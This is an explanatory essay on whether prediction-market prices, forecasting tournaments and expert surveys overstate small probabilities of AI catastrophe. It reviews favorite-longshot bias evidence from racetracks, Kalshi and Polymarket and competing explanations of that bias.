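# Why aggregated forecasts may misstate small probabilities of AI catastrophe

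## Market prices, crowd forecasts and what it means for a small probability to be wrong

An aggregated forecast combines many people's judgments into a single probability. Betting markets, forecasting tournaments and expert surveys have all produced such forecasts of the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) causes a disaster for all of humanity. Many of these probabilities are small, and the best-known fault in betting prices, which economists call the favorite-longshot bias, affects small probabilities. Gamblers who bet on unlikely outcomes, or longshots, lose more per dollar on average than those who bet on likely ones. The usual interpretation is that the odds overstate a longshot's chances, which raises the suspicion that forecasts of AI disaster do the same.

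An AI catastrophe is an event in which AI causes the death of a large share of humanity. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting exercise, set the threshold at 10% or more of all people within five years. AI extinction means that AI causes the death of all or nearly all humans, which would leave nobody to settle a bet.

### From many judgments to one number

Prediction markets trade event contracts, which pay one dollar if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) includes an example from Polymarket, a large online market, where someone who paid 8 cents for a contract on Donald Trump winning the 2024 presidential election gained 92 cents, a return of 1,150%. Had Trump lost, the buyer would have lost the 8 cents. A buyer who puts the chance at exactly 8% expects to break even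 at that price, which is why people read 8 cents as 8%. Traders set the price by buying and selling among themselves, whereas a sports bookmaker typically sets and adjusts its own odds (CFTC, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations*, 2026). The CFTC, the US derivatives regulator, counted more than $25 billion of trading in 2025 on the prediction markets registered with it.

Betting odds can also be converted to probabilities. At 99 to 1 against, a winning one-dollar bet earns 99 dollars of profit and returns the stake, so a bettor who backs horses at these odds breaks even if one in 100 wins. Odds of *a* to 1 against therefore imply a probability of 1/(*a* + 1). A bookmaker's implied probabilities for a whole race add up to more than 100% because they include a profit margin. Dividing each probability by the total removes the excess, but this assumes that the margin falls evenly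 on favorites and longshots, and economists disagree about whether it does.

Prediction markets have a smaller version of this problem. Analysts usually report the midpoint between the highest price buyers offer and the lowest price sellers will take (Asterisk, 2026). If buyers offer 1 cent for a contract and sellers want 3 cents, analysts report 2%, even though one price is three times the other. The same two-cent gap would hardly matter around a price of 50 cents.

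Forecasting platforms don't use trading. Metaculus, one of the best known, asks its users for probabilities and publishes their median, with more weight on recent forecasts. In its own example, three people enter 80%, 60% and 20%, and the community forecast is 60%. When the person at 60% withdraws, the forecast drops to 50%. Forecasters earn scores designed to reward them for entering their true beliefs, according to Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*.

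A tournament works in much the same way, with a fixed set of participants and often with prizes. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants, according to Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, which organized it. Eighty were superforecasters, chosen for their unusually accurate records in earlier tournaments, and 89 were experts. They worked through four stages of forecasting and discussion between June and October 2022.

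In the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, respondents are told to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point, and then to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The much-quoted figure is the median probability given to the last of these. It is conditional on the technology arriving, has no deadline, and covers more than extinction, so it does not estimate the same event as a tournament or market question. Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* let people bet play money on whether the survey's next median would exceed 5%.

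### Price, belief and frequency

People often call a price "the market's probability", which conflates the price, the traders' beliefs and the rate at which such events happen. The economist Charles Manski separated the first two in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (2004). He imagined traders who care only about expected winnings, whose budgets are unrelated to their beliefs, and who therefore stake everything on whichever side looks cheap. Let π be the price and *s* the share of traders who think the event is more likely than π. With an average budget of one dollar, these traders buy *s*/π contracts on the event, and the others buy (1 − *s*)/(1 − π) contracts against it. Every contract on one side needs a contract on the other, so the two quantities must be equal, which happens only when *s* = π.

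At a price of 1%, then, one trader in a hundred thinks the chance is above 1%, and the other ninety-nine think it is lower. The average belief could be anywhere from about 0.01% to about 1.99%. It is at the low end if the ninety-nine think the event is impossible and the one thinks its chance is barely above 1%. It is at the high end if the ninety-nine think the chance is just under 1% and the one is certain the event will happen. In general, at a price of π, the mean belief lies between π² and 2π − π².

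Manski concluded that prices near zero are very informative about mean beliefs, because the range of mean beliefs consistent with a price of 1% is under two percentage points wide, compared with fifty points at a price of 50%. But the range is proportionally wider at the lower price, where its top is 199 times its bottom, compared with three times at 50%.

Real traders seldom stake everything they have. In *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) assumed that traders have logarithmic utility, which means they value each doubling of wealth equally. At price π, a trader with wealth *y* and belief *q* then buys *y*(*q* − π)/(π(1 − π)) contracts. For a given wealth and price, this number is proportional to the gap between belief and price. Purchases and sales balance when the price equals the mean belief, or the wealth-weighted mean if richer traders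 hold different views. Under other attitudes to risk, and with moderately scattered beliefs, the price usually stayed within a percentage point of the mean belief, with the largest gaps at prices close to $0 and $1. A gap of one percentage point is small for an election, but it equals the full price of a contract trading at one cent.

*More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, replied to Manski that nobody had claimed price equals average belief, only that price is a good predictor of the event, perhaps the best. That seems right. Prices can be accurate even when many traders let their hopes guide them, because better-informed traders profit by correcting the price, and *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) cites a large tournament in which market prices beat the simple average of forecasters' stated probabilities. But the reply relies entirely on track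 record. The theoretical guarantee is weak, since the conditions that *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (2026) lists for price to equal probability include indifference to risk, shared starting beliefs, plenty of trading and no fees.

Track record means calibration, or how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. An analyst can check whether about 70% of the contracts that traded near 70% paid out, then do the same for other price ranges. A single outcome is little evidence either way. A week before the Omicron variant of the coronavirus hit, a contract on German COVID cases passing 35,000 stood at 3% on the exchange Kalshi, and it paid out. Asterisk counts that as a big miss, but if prices are well calibrated, about three in every hundred such contracts should pay out. Testing small probabilities also takes a great many cases. Among 100 independent events, the chance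 that none happens is 37% if each has a true probability of 1%, and 61% if each has a true probability of 0.5%, so seeing none is only weak evidence about which figure is right.

Forecasts can be well calibrated overall and still be biased on one kind of question. *Crowds Believe in You* found that prices on Manifold generally match outcomes well but overestimate how often people meet their own goals. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) makes a similar point about bias that varies with subject matter and time horizon, since a single calibration curve for all markets combines these differences. Good calibration also doesn't show that a forecaster can tell which events are more likely. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that on a set of unlikely events, a forecaster who always gives the base rate can look better calibrated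 than one who tries to tell the cases apart.

AI extinction can happen at most once, so there is no frequency to compare a forecast with. Calling a forecast of it too high means either that the evidence supports a lower probability or that the forecast belongs to a group whose events happen less often than forecasters state. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no suitable group exists. If they are right, we can't use racetrack betting or the good record of prediction markets on elections to judge forecasts of AI extinction.

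### Half a percentage point or a factor of two

If a contract trades at 1 cent and the event has a 0.5% chance, the absolute error is half a percentage point and the price is too high by a factor of two. If a contract trades at 50.5 cents and the chance is 50%, the absolute error is the same, but the relative error is only 1%.

A bettor's expected return depends on the relative error. Someone who pays π for a $1 contract on an event with true probability *p* can expect a return of *p*/π − 1, a loss of 50 cents on the dollar in the first case and about one cent in the second. Studies of the favorite-longshot bias usually report returns, so they too measure relative error. On Polymarket, purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar, which means those contracts paid off about four-fifths as often as their average price implied. However, the margin of error includes zero loss, and the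 result changes with how the contracts are grouped.

Summaries of accuracy tend to use absolute error. Manifold advertises that its forecasts are on average within 4 percentage points of the true probability. A question priced at 1% would be within that margin whether the true chance was 5% or zero.

For decisions about catastrophe, relative error usually matters more than absolute error. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones starts from the roughly $10 million that US policymakers assign to a life and reasons that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of economic output per head. Spread over two decades, that could justify spending 5% of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending works. If the true risk is 0.5%, the same arithmetic gives $50,000 and 2.5%. Estimating the risk at 1% therefore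 doubles the apparent value of prevention and can move it ahead of other uses of the money. At a true risk of 50%, an error of half a percentage point also misstates the value by $50,000 per person, but that would rarely change a plan because the total is $5 million.

In a yes-or-no choice, by contrast, an error matters only if it puts the forecast on the wrong side of the decision threshold. In lecture slides, Jones (2025) calculates the largest one-time chance of killing everyone that a society should accept in return for AI-driven growth. It is 33% under logarithmic utility and 2% or less under stronger aversion to risk. If the threshold is 2%, forecasting 1% when the correct figure is 0.5% doesn't change the decision, but forecasting 3% when the correct figure is 1.5% reverses it, even though both forecasts are double the correct figure.

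### The argument from betting markets to AI

The suspicion that forecasts of AI catastrophe run too high can be put as an argument in four steps:

1. Markets overprice longshots.
2. Markets and other aggregated forecasts treat AI catastrophe as a longshot.
3. Whatever causes the overpricing in betting markets also operates on forecasts of AI catastrophe.
4. So those forecasts are too high.

Decades of racetrack data support Step 1, although the bias varies between markets. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found it in Polymarket's politics and cryptocurrency contracts but not in its sports contracts.

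Step 2 is less obvious than it looks. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of AI extinction by 2100 at 0.38% and the median AI expert put it at 3%, both of which are longshots. Market prices are scarcer, since the AI contracts that Asterisk found on Kalshi and Polymarket mostly concern which company will have the best model on a given date. On Manifold, which uses play money, a market with seven traders put the chance that AI would kill more than 5% of humanity before 2030 at 5% in March 2025. Accrue's *Manifold Creator*, a tracking page, listed a market with 814 traders that put the chance of AI wiping out humanity before 2100 at 14% in June 2026. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe count a contract as a longshot only below 10 cents, so the market at 14% would not qualify.

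Most of the difficulty is in step 3, because economists disagree about the cause. *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias* (Snowberg and Wolfers, 2010) sets out two main explanations: gamblers may enjoy risk and knowingly overpay for a small chance of a large win, or they may misjudge small probabilities. The paper's tests favored misjudgment. Which explanation is right matters a great deal for AI, since tournaments and surveys involve no bets. A taste for risk cannot inflate survey answers when respondents have nothing to win, but people who misjudge small probabilities at the racetrack may well misjudge them on a questionnaire too. Other explanations involve trading costs, or sellers having to lock up 99 cents for years in the hope of earning one cent. These could distort a long-dated market on AI catastrophe but would not affect a survey.

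The conclusion could also be true for reasons unrelated to betting. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that AI forecasts run high because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. If step 3 fails, the racetrack evidence no longer supports step 4, but the forecasts may still be too high.

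## How far betting prices overstate unlikely outcomes

### Racetracks

Richard Griffith first reported the favorite-longshot bias in 1949, from the odds at American horse races. The most detailed American records come from Snowberg and Wolfers, who obtained data on all 6.4 million horse starts in the United States from 1992 to 2001. American tracks use a pari-mutuel market, in which the track pools the bets on a race, takes a cut, and shares the rest among the winning tickets, so the odds on a horse depend on its share of the money bet.

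Bettors in these pools lost an average of 23 cents per dollar if they picked horses at random, 5.5 cents if they always backed the favorite, and about 61 cents if they backed only horses at 100 to 1 or longer. Losses were roughly constant, at about 18 cents per dollar, for odds between 4 to 1 and 9 to 1, and most of the increase in losses came at odds longer than 9 to 1.

At odds of exactly 100 to 1, a winning $1 bet returns $101, so an average loss of 61% means that about 0.39% of the horses at those odds won, or one in 259. The odds alone imply a chance of 0.99%, but some of the gap is the track's cut. If the track keeps 18% of the pool, bettors have put 0.81% of the money on each of these horses, about twice its real chance of winning.

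Snowberg and Wolfers compared their results with data on 2.7 million starts in Australia and 380,000 in Britain, and with estimates from five earlier studies, including Griffith's. The bias looked similar in all of them, even though bookmakers set the odds in Britain and compete with a state-run pool in Australia. The known exceptions are studies of about 5,300 races in Hong Kong and 1,700 in Japan, which found no bias.

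Snowberg and Wolfers found no profit from betting on extreme favorites in any of their datasets, although these bets lost less than others. Richard Thaler and William Ziemba had suggested in their 1988 review of racetrack research that such bets make money on average. Several older studies reported that bettors shun favorites even more in the last race of the day, when most are trying to win back losses, but the difference was not statistically significant in the larger dataset.

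The American figures are also old, dating from 2001. *Pari-mutuel betting markets* (Ziemba, 2023) describes professional syndicates that operate at racetracks like hedge funds, so the size of the bias may have changed since then.

### Kalshi

*Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) studies Kalshi from its opening in 2021 to April 2025. The sample has 46,282 contracts on 12,403 events and excludes hourly markets and contracts with less than $1,000 of trading. For each contract, the researchers took the last price before the market closed and, where available, the prices at 24-hour intervals over the previous ten days. This gave 156,986 prices for the Yes side and as many for the No side. The abstract's figure of over 300,000 contracts counts these prices.

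Buyers of Kalshi contracts that cost 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money after fees. Losses shrank as prices rose, and buyers made small gains above 50 cents, which were statistically significant above 70 cents. Fees explain little of the loss on cheap contracts, because during this period Kalshi charged a trader who accepted an offer about a third of a cent on a 5-cent contract, or 7% of the stake.

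Before fees, one trader's loss on Kalshi is another's gain, so the average dollar breaks even. The average contract still lost 20%, because this average counts cheap and expensive contracts equally. Bürgi and colleagues illustrate this with a 5-cent contract that wins 3% of the time and a 95-cent contract that wins 98% of the time. On average, the first loses 40% and the second gains about 3%, even though the second price is further from the true chance.

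They also fitted a straight line to the profits on Yes contracts. At a price of *P* cents, the average profit before fees was −1.74 + 0.034*P* cents. On this line, a 5-cent contract loses about 1.6 cents, a 51-cent contract breaks even and a 95-cent contract gains about 1.5 cents. The most traded fifth of contracts had nearly the same slope as the full sample, and the slope was steepest where the average transaction was largest, so neither heavy trading nor large stakes removed the bias. It appeared among both the traders who posted offers and those who accepted them, although the second group lost far more (31% on the average contract, against 10%).

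The slope fell from 0.048 in 2024 to 0.021 in early 2025, which Bürgi and colleagues see as some evidence that the bias is fading. But the constant term hardly moved, and the fitted lines show improvement only in cheap No contracts. A 5-cent No contract was overpriced by about 2.8 cents in 2024 and 0.1 cents in 2025, while a 5-cent Yes contract was overpriced by about 1.6 cents in 2024 and 1.7 cents in 2025. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that the bias did not fade for cheap Yes contracts, which include bets that an AI catastrophe will happen.

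Not every prediction market shows this pattern. Bürgi and colleagues cite an earlier study that found no favorite-longshot bias on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a university exchange that limits stakes.

### Polymarket and the choice of what to count

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe get three estimates from the same Polymarket purchases below 10 cents, one of which is the loss of 19.3 cents per dollar. Their data cover 588 million trades by 2.48 million accounts between November 2022 and March 2026. For each purchase in a resolved market, they calculated what the buyer would have gained or lost by holding the contract to the end. Contracts bought below 10 cents accounted for 18% of these purchases but only 1.2% of the money spent, or $273.6 million.

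Polymarket lists related contracts under a common heading that it calls an event. A presidential election is one event, with a separate contract for each candidate. The average return on longshots depends on whether each dollar, each contract or each event counts equally:

| What counts equally | Return below 10 cents | 95% interval | Payout rate minus price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each dollar | −19.3% | −47.0% to +8.3% | −0.23 points |
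| Each contract | −6.3% | −8.4% to −4.2% | +0.24 points |
| Each event | +4.1% | +1.3% to +6.9% | +0.20 points |

Contracts bought at 90 cents or more earned small positive returns by all three methods, between 0.3% and 0.8%.

The average return on longshots can change sign depending on whether it is calculated per contract, per event or per dollar bet. Suppose one event has a single longshot contract that returns +20%, and a second event has nine that each return −10%. The average return is −7% per contract but +5% per event. If bettors put 95% of their money into the second event, the average return per dollar is −8.5%.

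Something similar happened on Polymarket. The 1,836 events with more than 25 contracts each contained 86,161 of the contracts with longshot purchases, and these contracts lost 34% on average. These events get 15% of the weight in the average when each contract counts equally, but less than 1% when each event does. In the nearly 200,000 events with a single contract, longshots lost only 2.3%. Returns didn't fall steadily as the number of contracts rose, though, since the average longshot contract gained 40% in events with two to five contracts. Giving each event the same weight raises the overall return by about 10 percentage points. Weighting events by the money spent on longshots then lowers it by 23 points, because bettors spent most heavily in events where longshots did badly.

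The right figure depends on the question. The dollar figure measures what longshot buyers would have lost as a group. Someone deciding how far to trust a single price needs something closer to the contract average. The event average counts an election with thirty contracts once instead of thirty times, which matters because those contracts don't succeed or fail independently.

Both negative figures are uncertain. The contract average depends heavily on recent markets. It changes from −6.3% to +30.7% when markets due to close in the last 90 days of the records are excluded. The dollar figure stays negative with the same exclusion, at −24.4%, but its interval in the full sample is very wide. Much of that width comes from the cheapest contracts. Without purchases at 2 cents or less, the loss is 23.8%, with an interval from 12.8% to 34.7%.

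In the middle row of the table, contracts paid out more often than their prices implied, yet buyers lost money on average. Both can be true because one column averages the gap between payout rate and price in percentage points, while the other averages returns as a percentage of each contract's price. Suppose a 1-cent contract has a 0.5% chance of paying out and an 8-cent contract has a 9% chance. The first price is half a point too high and the second is one point too low, so on average the contracts pay out a quarter of a point more often than their prices imply. But the first contract has an expected return of −50% and the second +12.5%, which average to about −19%.

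The 19.3% loss looks larger than the pricing error that caused it, which was 0.23 percentage points. Buyers spent $273.6 million on 23.4 billion contracts, an average of 1.17 cents each. That price implied that 1.17% of the contracts would pay out, but only about 0.94% did. The difference is about 19% of the average price, calculated from unrounded figures.

### Sports, weather and politics

The bias also depends on the subject. In Polymarket's politics contracts, longshots lost 46% per dollar and 16% per contract, compared with 13% and 15% in cryptocurrency contracts. Finance longshots lost 72% per dollar but only 2.6% per contract, so bettors had concentrated their money in a few bad bets. Sports longshots gained 18% per dollar (interval −75% to +111%) and 2.4% per contract, but both intervals include zero. Sports has more contracts than any other category, and Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe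 point out that the bias should appear there too if people overrate small chances everywhere.

Earlier research on sports betting is mixed as well. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) cites studies of American baseball and hockey betting that found the reverse bias, with longshots priced too low. The paper also analyzes 23 million Kalshi trades on basketball, baseball and hockey games between March and May 2026, sorted by the time left until the market closed. In hockey, prices between half an hour and four hours before the close matched how often the outcomes occurred almost exactly. In the last ten minutes, contracts trading at 10 to 40 cents almost never paid out. Basketball and baseball showed the same change, but milder.

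Some of this late error may come from the sorting, since nobody knows during a close game exactly when it will end. If a hockey team that is one goal behind ties the game in the last minute, the game goes to overtime and the market closes later. Trades made before the goal may fall outside the ten-minute group. The group therefore includes the trailing teams that lost but leaves out many that recovered, so prices for trailing teams would look too high even if traders had judged the chances correctly.

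Moshrefi also looked at parlays, contracts that pay only if several events all happen. If the events are independent, the fair price is the product of the separate prices, so three 50-cent contracts make a parlay worth 12.5 cents. Kalshi's parlays on different games cost more than this product, even when the separate prices came from the period in which they matched outcomes well, and the excess grew with the number of events. A market can therefore overprice an unlikely combination while pricing each part correctly.

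Weather markets misprice favorites more than longshots. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* covers 2,189 events on the daily maximum temperature in ten cities. Favorites priced at 75 to 95 cents were about 10 percentage points too expensive six hours before the temperature peaked. Longshots were about 0.9 points too expensive two days before the peak and slightly too cheap between nine and three hours before it. The longshot error was too small to exploit. In July 2026, bets against outcomes priced at 10 cents or less, placed 30 to 48 hours ahead, won 97.8% of the time but still lost 0.13% before fees.

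The widest comparison across subjects is by Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, who used 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket. Le works with odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), and fits the equation

log(true odds) = *a* + *b* × log(price odds)

separately for each subject and time to close. If prices are well calibrated, *a* is zero and *b* is one. When *a* is near zero, a slope *b* above one means that prices sit too close to 50%, so that longshots cost too much and favorites too little. A slope below one means that prices are too extreme. Some of the slopes on Kalshi were:

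| Subject | 3–6 hours before close | 24–48 hours | 1 week–1 month | Over 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.32 | 1.52 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 0.90 | 1.08 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| Cryptocurrency | 1.07 | 1.21 | 1.09 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 1.03 | 0.82 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.73 | 0.97 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.11 | 0.96 |

Politics stands out, with a slope of 1.83. At that slope, and with *a* at zero, a political contract priced at 70 cents has a true chance of about 83%, and one priced at 10 cents has a true chance of about 1.8%. The 10-cent price would then be more than five times too high, a much larger error than the Polymarket returns suggest. The slopes are imprecise, however, and Le estimates that about half of the variation between them is noise.

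Bürgi and colleagues got a different result for politics on the same exchange. Their slope for political contracts was among the smallest of any category and not statistically different from zero, although they also found that low-priced political Yes contracts were too expensive. The studies probably disagree partly because Bürgi and colleagues count each daily price once and go back only ten days, whereas Le covers all horizons and gives large trades more weight. When Le counted every trade equally, the political slope fell by 0.33 on average.

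### Prices below 1%

A platform's overall accuracy score is almost no help in judging its prices for rare events. In March 2025 Polymarket reported that its prices were 90.4% accurate a month before markets resolved, counting a price as correct if it was on the right side of 50 cents. But *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) found that 74% of Polymarket's Yes/No markets resolved No, so always answering No would score 74%. The measure also counts prices of 1 cent and 30 cents as equally correct if the event doesn't happen.

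Fan and colleagues looked at 208 unscheduled geopolitical events that happened, such as military strikes. A day before the first news report, prices had correctly predicted only 56% of them, compared with all 51 central-bank rate decisions in a parallel sample. A market can therefore have a high accuracy score and still miss many of the events that matter most. This doesn't prove that the prices were too low, because the sample leaves out events that traders feared but that never happened.

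Most of the betting records become sparse or stop near 1%. Kalshi's lowest price is 1 cent, so someone who buys a contract on a one-in-a-thousand event pays at least ten times its fair value, even if every trader knows the true chance. Snowberg and Wolfers's return curve extends only to odds of around 200 to 1, or about 0.5%. Le's main analysis leaves out all prices below 5 cents. When Fan and colleagues score forecasts, they raise any probability below 0.5% to 0.5%.

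Polymarket has plenty of purchases at very low prices, but they don't consistently show overpricing. The overpricing is clearest for moderately unlikely outcomes. When each contract counts equally, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe find prices too high in every band from 4 cents to about 50. The error is largest at around 35 cents, at almost six percentage points. Below 10 cents it is never more than about half a point, and it is positive in some bands and negative in others. Purchases below 5 cents lost an average of 17.9% when weighted by dollars spent and 0.5% when each contract counts equally, but gained 8.0% when each event counts equally.

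More trading will not quickly show how far prices overstate very unlikely outcomes. Distinguishing a true rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05% takes about 20,000 independent events, of which we would expect 20 to happen at the higher rate and 10 at the lower. Polymarket had trading in about 255,000 events by March 2026, but more than 90% of them were about cryptocurrency or sports. Another 7,248 were about politics and 1,016 about technology, and only some of those had contracts priced near 0.1%.

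Without such data, any correction has to extend a pattern from higher prices, and the result depends on which pattern the analyst chooses. Bürgi and colleagues' straight line would give a 1-cent contract a negative chance of paying out. Polymarket's pooled error can be read as a fixed 0.23 percentage points or as 19% of the price. The first reading would correct a price of 0.3% to 0.07%, and the second would correct it to 0.24%. Le's slopes for political contracts more than a month from closing are 1.73 on Kalshi and 1.08 on Polymarket. If *a* is zero and the slopes still hold at 1 cent, the true chance at that price is about 0.04% with the Kalshi slope and 0.7% with the Polymarket slope, about twenty times as high.

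## Risk-seeking or misjudged odds

How far to mark down a price of 1 cent depends partly on why bettors overpay for longshots. The two oldest explanations are that they seek risk, knowingly accepting a worse average return for a small chance of a large win, and that they overestimate small probabilities.

The misjudgment explanation goes back to Griffith's 1949 paper, *Odds Adjustments by American Horse-Race Bettors*. After allowing for the track's cut, Griffith found that bettors put too much money on horses with less than about a 16% chance of winning and too little on the rest. When he repeated the count for August 1934, when bettors had far less to spend than in 1947, the crossover came at 18%. A laboratory experiment published in 1948 had found a similar crossover in people's bids for uncertain prizes. *The Longshot Bias Is a Context Effect* describes this early interpretation as one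 about beliefs, but Griffith wrote that the effect could be either an error in judging odds or "a preference of odds".

Martin Weitzman developed the risk-seeking explanation in 1965. *Empirical Evidence on the Preferences of Racetrack Bettors* (Jullien and Salanié, 2005) describes his method. He sorted the horses from 12,000 New York races into 257 classes by their odds and imagined a single typical bettor, "Mr. Avmart", who was equally happy to bet on any class. Since longshots returned less on average, Mr. Avmart had to value large wins more than in proportion to their size. Mukhtar Ali got a similar result in 1977 from 20,247 races. On Ali's estimate, a $100 payout is worth about 227 times as much to the bettor as a $1 payout.

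### Two conditions that fit the same odds

Snowberg and Wolfers express each explanation as a condition on the odds. Suppose a horse has a true chance *p* of winning and odds of *O* to 1, so a winning $1 bet returns *O* + 1 dollars. A bettor who knows *p* and cares only about average winnings is indifferent between betting and not betting when *p*(*O* + 1) = 1.

A risk-seeking bettor also knows *p* but values money by a utility function *U*. If losing the dollar has a utility of zero and keeping it has a utility of one, the bettor is indifferent when

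*p* × *U*(*O*) = 1.

A bettor who misjudges probabilities values money in proportion to its amount but replaces *p* with a weight *w*(*p*), and is indifferent when

*w*(*p*) × (*O* + 1) = 1.

The results can be similar, as with horses at 100 to 1, which won about one race in 259. On one utility curve that Snowberg and Wolfers fitted, each extra dollar of winnings is worth about 1.7% more than the one before to someone betting $1 at a time. Getting $101 back is then worth about 266 times as much as keeping the dollar, so the bettor will accept 100 to 1 on a horse that wins one race in 266, which is very close to the actual rate.

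For the weights they used a formula from the economist Drazen Prelec,

*w*(*p*) = exp(−(−ln *p*)^*a*),

in which *a* = 1 means no distortion and lower values raise small probabilities and reduce large ones. The best fit was *a* = 0.928. This turns a true chance of 0.39%, or one in 259, into 0.74%, which is not far from the 0.81% of the money that bettors put on such a horse. It turns 1% into 1.6%, 10% into 11.4% and 90% into 88%.

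Both explanations fit, and more data on win bets would not help tell them apart, because a utility curve with correct beliefs can reproduce any pattern of returns, and so can a weighting curve with no taste for risk. Several other theories have the same problem. Snowberg and Wolfers show that bettors who enjoy bragging about a win at long odds, or who like a lopsided chance of a big prize without liking risk in general, would produce the same odds as risk-seeking bettors.

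Researchers can use win bets to separate risk-seeking from misjudged odds only if they assume a shape for one of the curves. Jullien and Salanié assumed a utility curve of the kind just described and estimated the weights from 34,443 British races. The weights on winning were almost equal to the true probabilities and, if anything, deviated slightly in the opposite direction from the one Griffith's explanation requires. When they let bettors weight the chance of losing separately, they found a clear distortion. Bettors acted as if losing were more likely than it was, most of all when the true chance of losing was around 20%. On this estimate, part of the bias comes from bettors avoiding strong favorites because they overweight the small chance of losing. But bettors who simply enjoy backing longshots more would produce the same odds, and Jullien and Salanié accept that they cannot distinguish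 these explanations with their data.

### Exactas, quinellas and trifectas

Racetracks also sell compound bets. An exacta names the first two horses in order, a quinella the first two in either order, and a trifecta the first three in order. Snowberg and Wolfers estimated both curves from win bets and then checked which one better predicted the prices of these compound bets, for which the two explanations imply different prices.

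Suppose horse A is at 4 to 1 and horse B is at 9 to 1. Under the misjudgment explanation, bettors act as if A has a 20% chance of winning and B has 10%. To price an exacta on A then B, they also need B's chance of coming second if A wins. Snowberg and Wolfers treat the contest for second place as a new race without A, so B's share of the remaining 80% is 10/80, or 12.5%. The exacta's weight is then 20% × 12.5% = 2.5%, or odds of 39 to 1. For B then A, the weight is 10% × 20/90 = 2.2%, or 44 to 1. A quinella pays in both cases, so its weight is the sum, 4.7%, or about 20 to 1. The average odds in the data for such pairs were 39, 44 and 20 to 1.

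The risk-seeking explanation predicts shorter odds. The utility curve above gives odds of about 33 to 1 and 36 to 1 for the two exactas. An exacta is a longshot even when neither horse is, so a bettor who likes long odds should pay extra for it. A bettor who misjudges one stage at a time makes only small errors here, because 20% and 12.5% are not very small probabilities.

The full comparison used 206,808 races for which the records include the payoff on at least one kind of compound bet. Errors are averages, as a percentage of the actual price:

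| Bet | Races | Error if risk-seeking | Error if misjudgment | Misjudgment closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exacta | 197,551 | 34.3% | 28.0% | 57.9% of races |
| Quinella | 70,169 | 39.0% | 36.3% | 54.0% of races |
| Trifecta | 137,756 | 100% | 57.4% | 71.1% of races |

The rule for second place is only an approximation. An injured favorite, for example, is unlikely to come second. Snowberg and Wolfers therefore repeated the comparison using the observed frequencies of second-place finishes, and misjudged odds again explained all three bets better than risk-seeking did.

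Their last test compares exacta and quinella prices in the same race. Together, the two prices imply a probability that, of the top two finishers, the favored horse came first. In 60,288 races, the misjudgment model's probabilities rose with the actual results (a coefficient of 0.63), while the risk-seeking model's moved in the wrong direction (−0.59). The negative coefficient arises because the records give prices only for winning combinations. In the risk-seeking model, much of the price of an exacta at 39 to 1 reflects bettors' love of risk, so the model gives a low probability to whichever order of finish actually occurred.

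The misjudgment model fits better than the risk-seeking model in these tests, but its exacta prices are still off by 28% on average, and neither model fits well when both horses are at long odds. Snowberg and Wolfers could not price any bet at odds beyond 200 to 1, which excludes many trifectas.

The result also depends on how bettors think about a compound bet. In the winning model, they weight each stage and multiply the weights, *w*(*p*₁) × *w*(*p*₂). If they instead worked out the combined chance and then misjudged it, *w*(*p*₁ × *p*₂), the misjudgment model would predict exactly the same exacta prices as the risk-seeking model and would also fail the test. The test is therefore evidence against every theory in which bettors treat an exacta as a single gamble, including some theories of misjudgment. Snowberg and Wolfers defend the stage-by-stage version by citing experiments in which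 people fail to combine the steps of a two-step lottery.

Neither risk-seeking nor misjudged odds easily explains the differences between racetracks. *Parallax and Tax* (2019) reports that favorites return much more than longshots at some tracks but have the same expected return at others. Either explanation would require bettors' psychology to change from one track to the next.

### Habitual longshot buyers on Polymarket

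Racetrack data show prices but not who placed the bets. Polymarket's records identify accounts, and Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe used them to look for risk-seeking bettors. They reasoned that if a taste for long odds drives the bias, some accounts should keep buying longshots and bear the resulting losses.

Each month the researchers calculated the share of each account's spending over the previous six months that went to contracts below 10 cents. They compared this with the share expected from the account's trading volume, activity and choice of subjects. They classified the tenth of accounts that most exceeded their expected share as habitual longshot buyers, then recorded what those accounts bought the following month.

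The habit persisted. These accounts made 26.6% of the next month's longshot purchases by value. Six months later, when the purchase histories no longer overlapped, 30.4% of the accounts that could be reclassified were still in the top tenth. Yet their longshots returned −22.0%, compared with −20.3% for other accounts, and they bore 22.6% of gross losses, less than their share of spending. Among longshots with no recorded resale by the buyer, habitual buyers lost about 35% of what they paid, while everyone else lost about 55%.

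This is good evidence against the idea that a small group of thrill-seekers bears most of the losses, but weaker evidence against risk-seeking in general. Two people who buy the same contract at the same moment get the same return, whatever their motives. If many traders mildly like long odds, longshots will be overpriced for everyone, and habitual buyers will do no worse than occasional ones. Weitzman's Mr. Avmart stands for a crowd of identical bettors, so Weitzman's version of the theory doesn't predict a group of unusually heavy losers.

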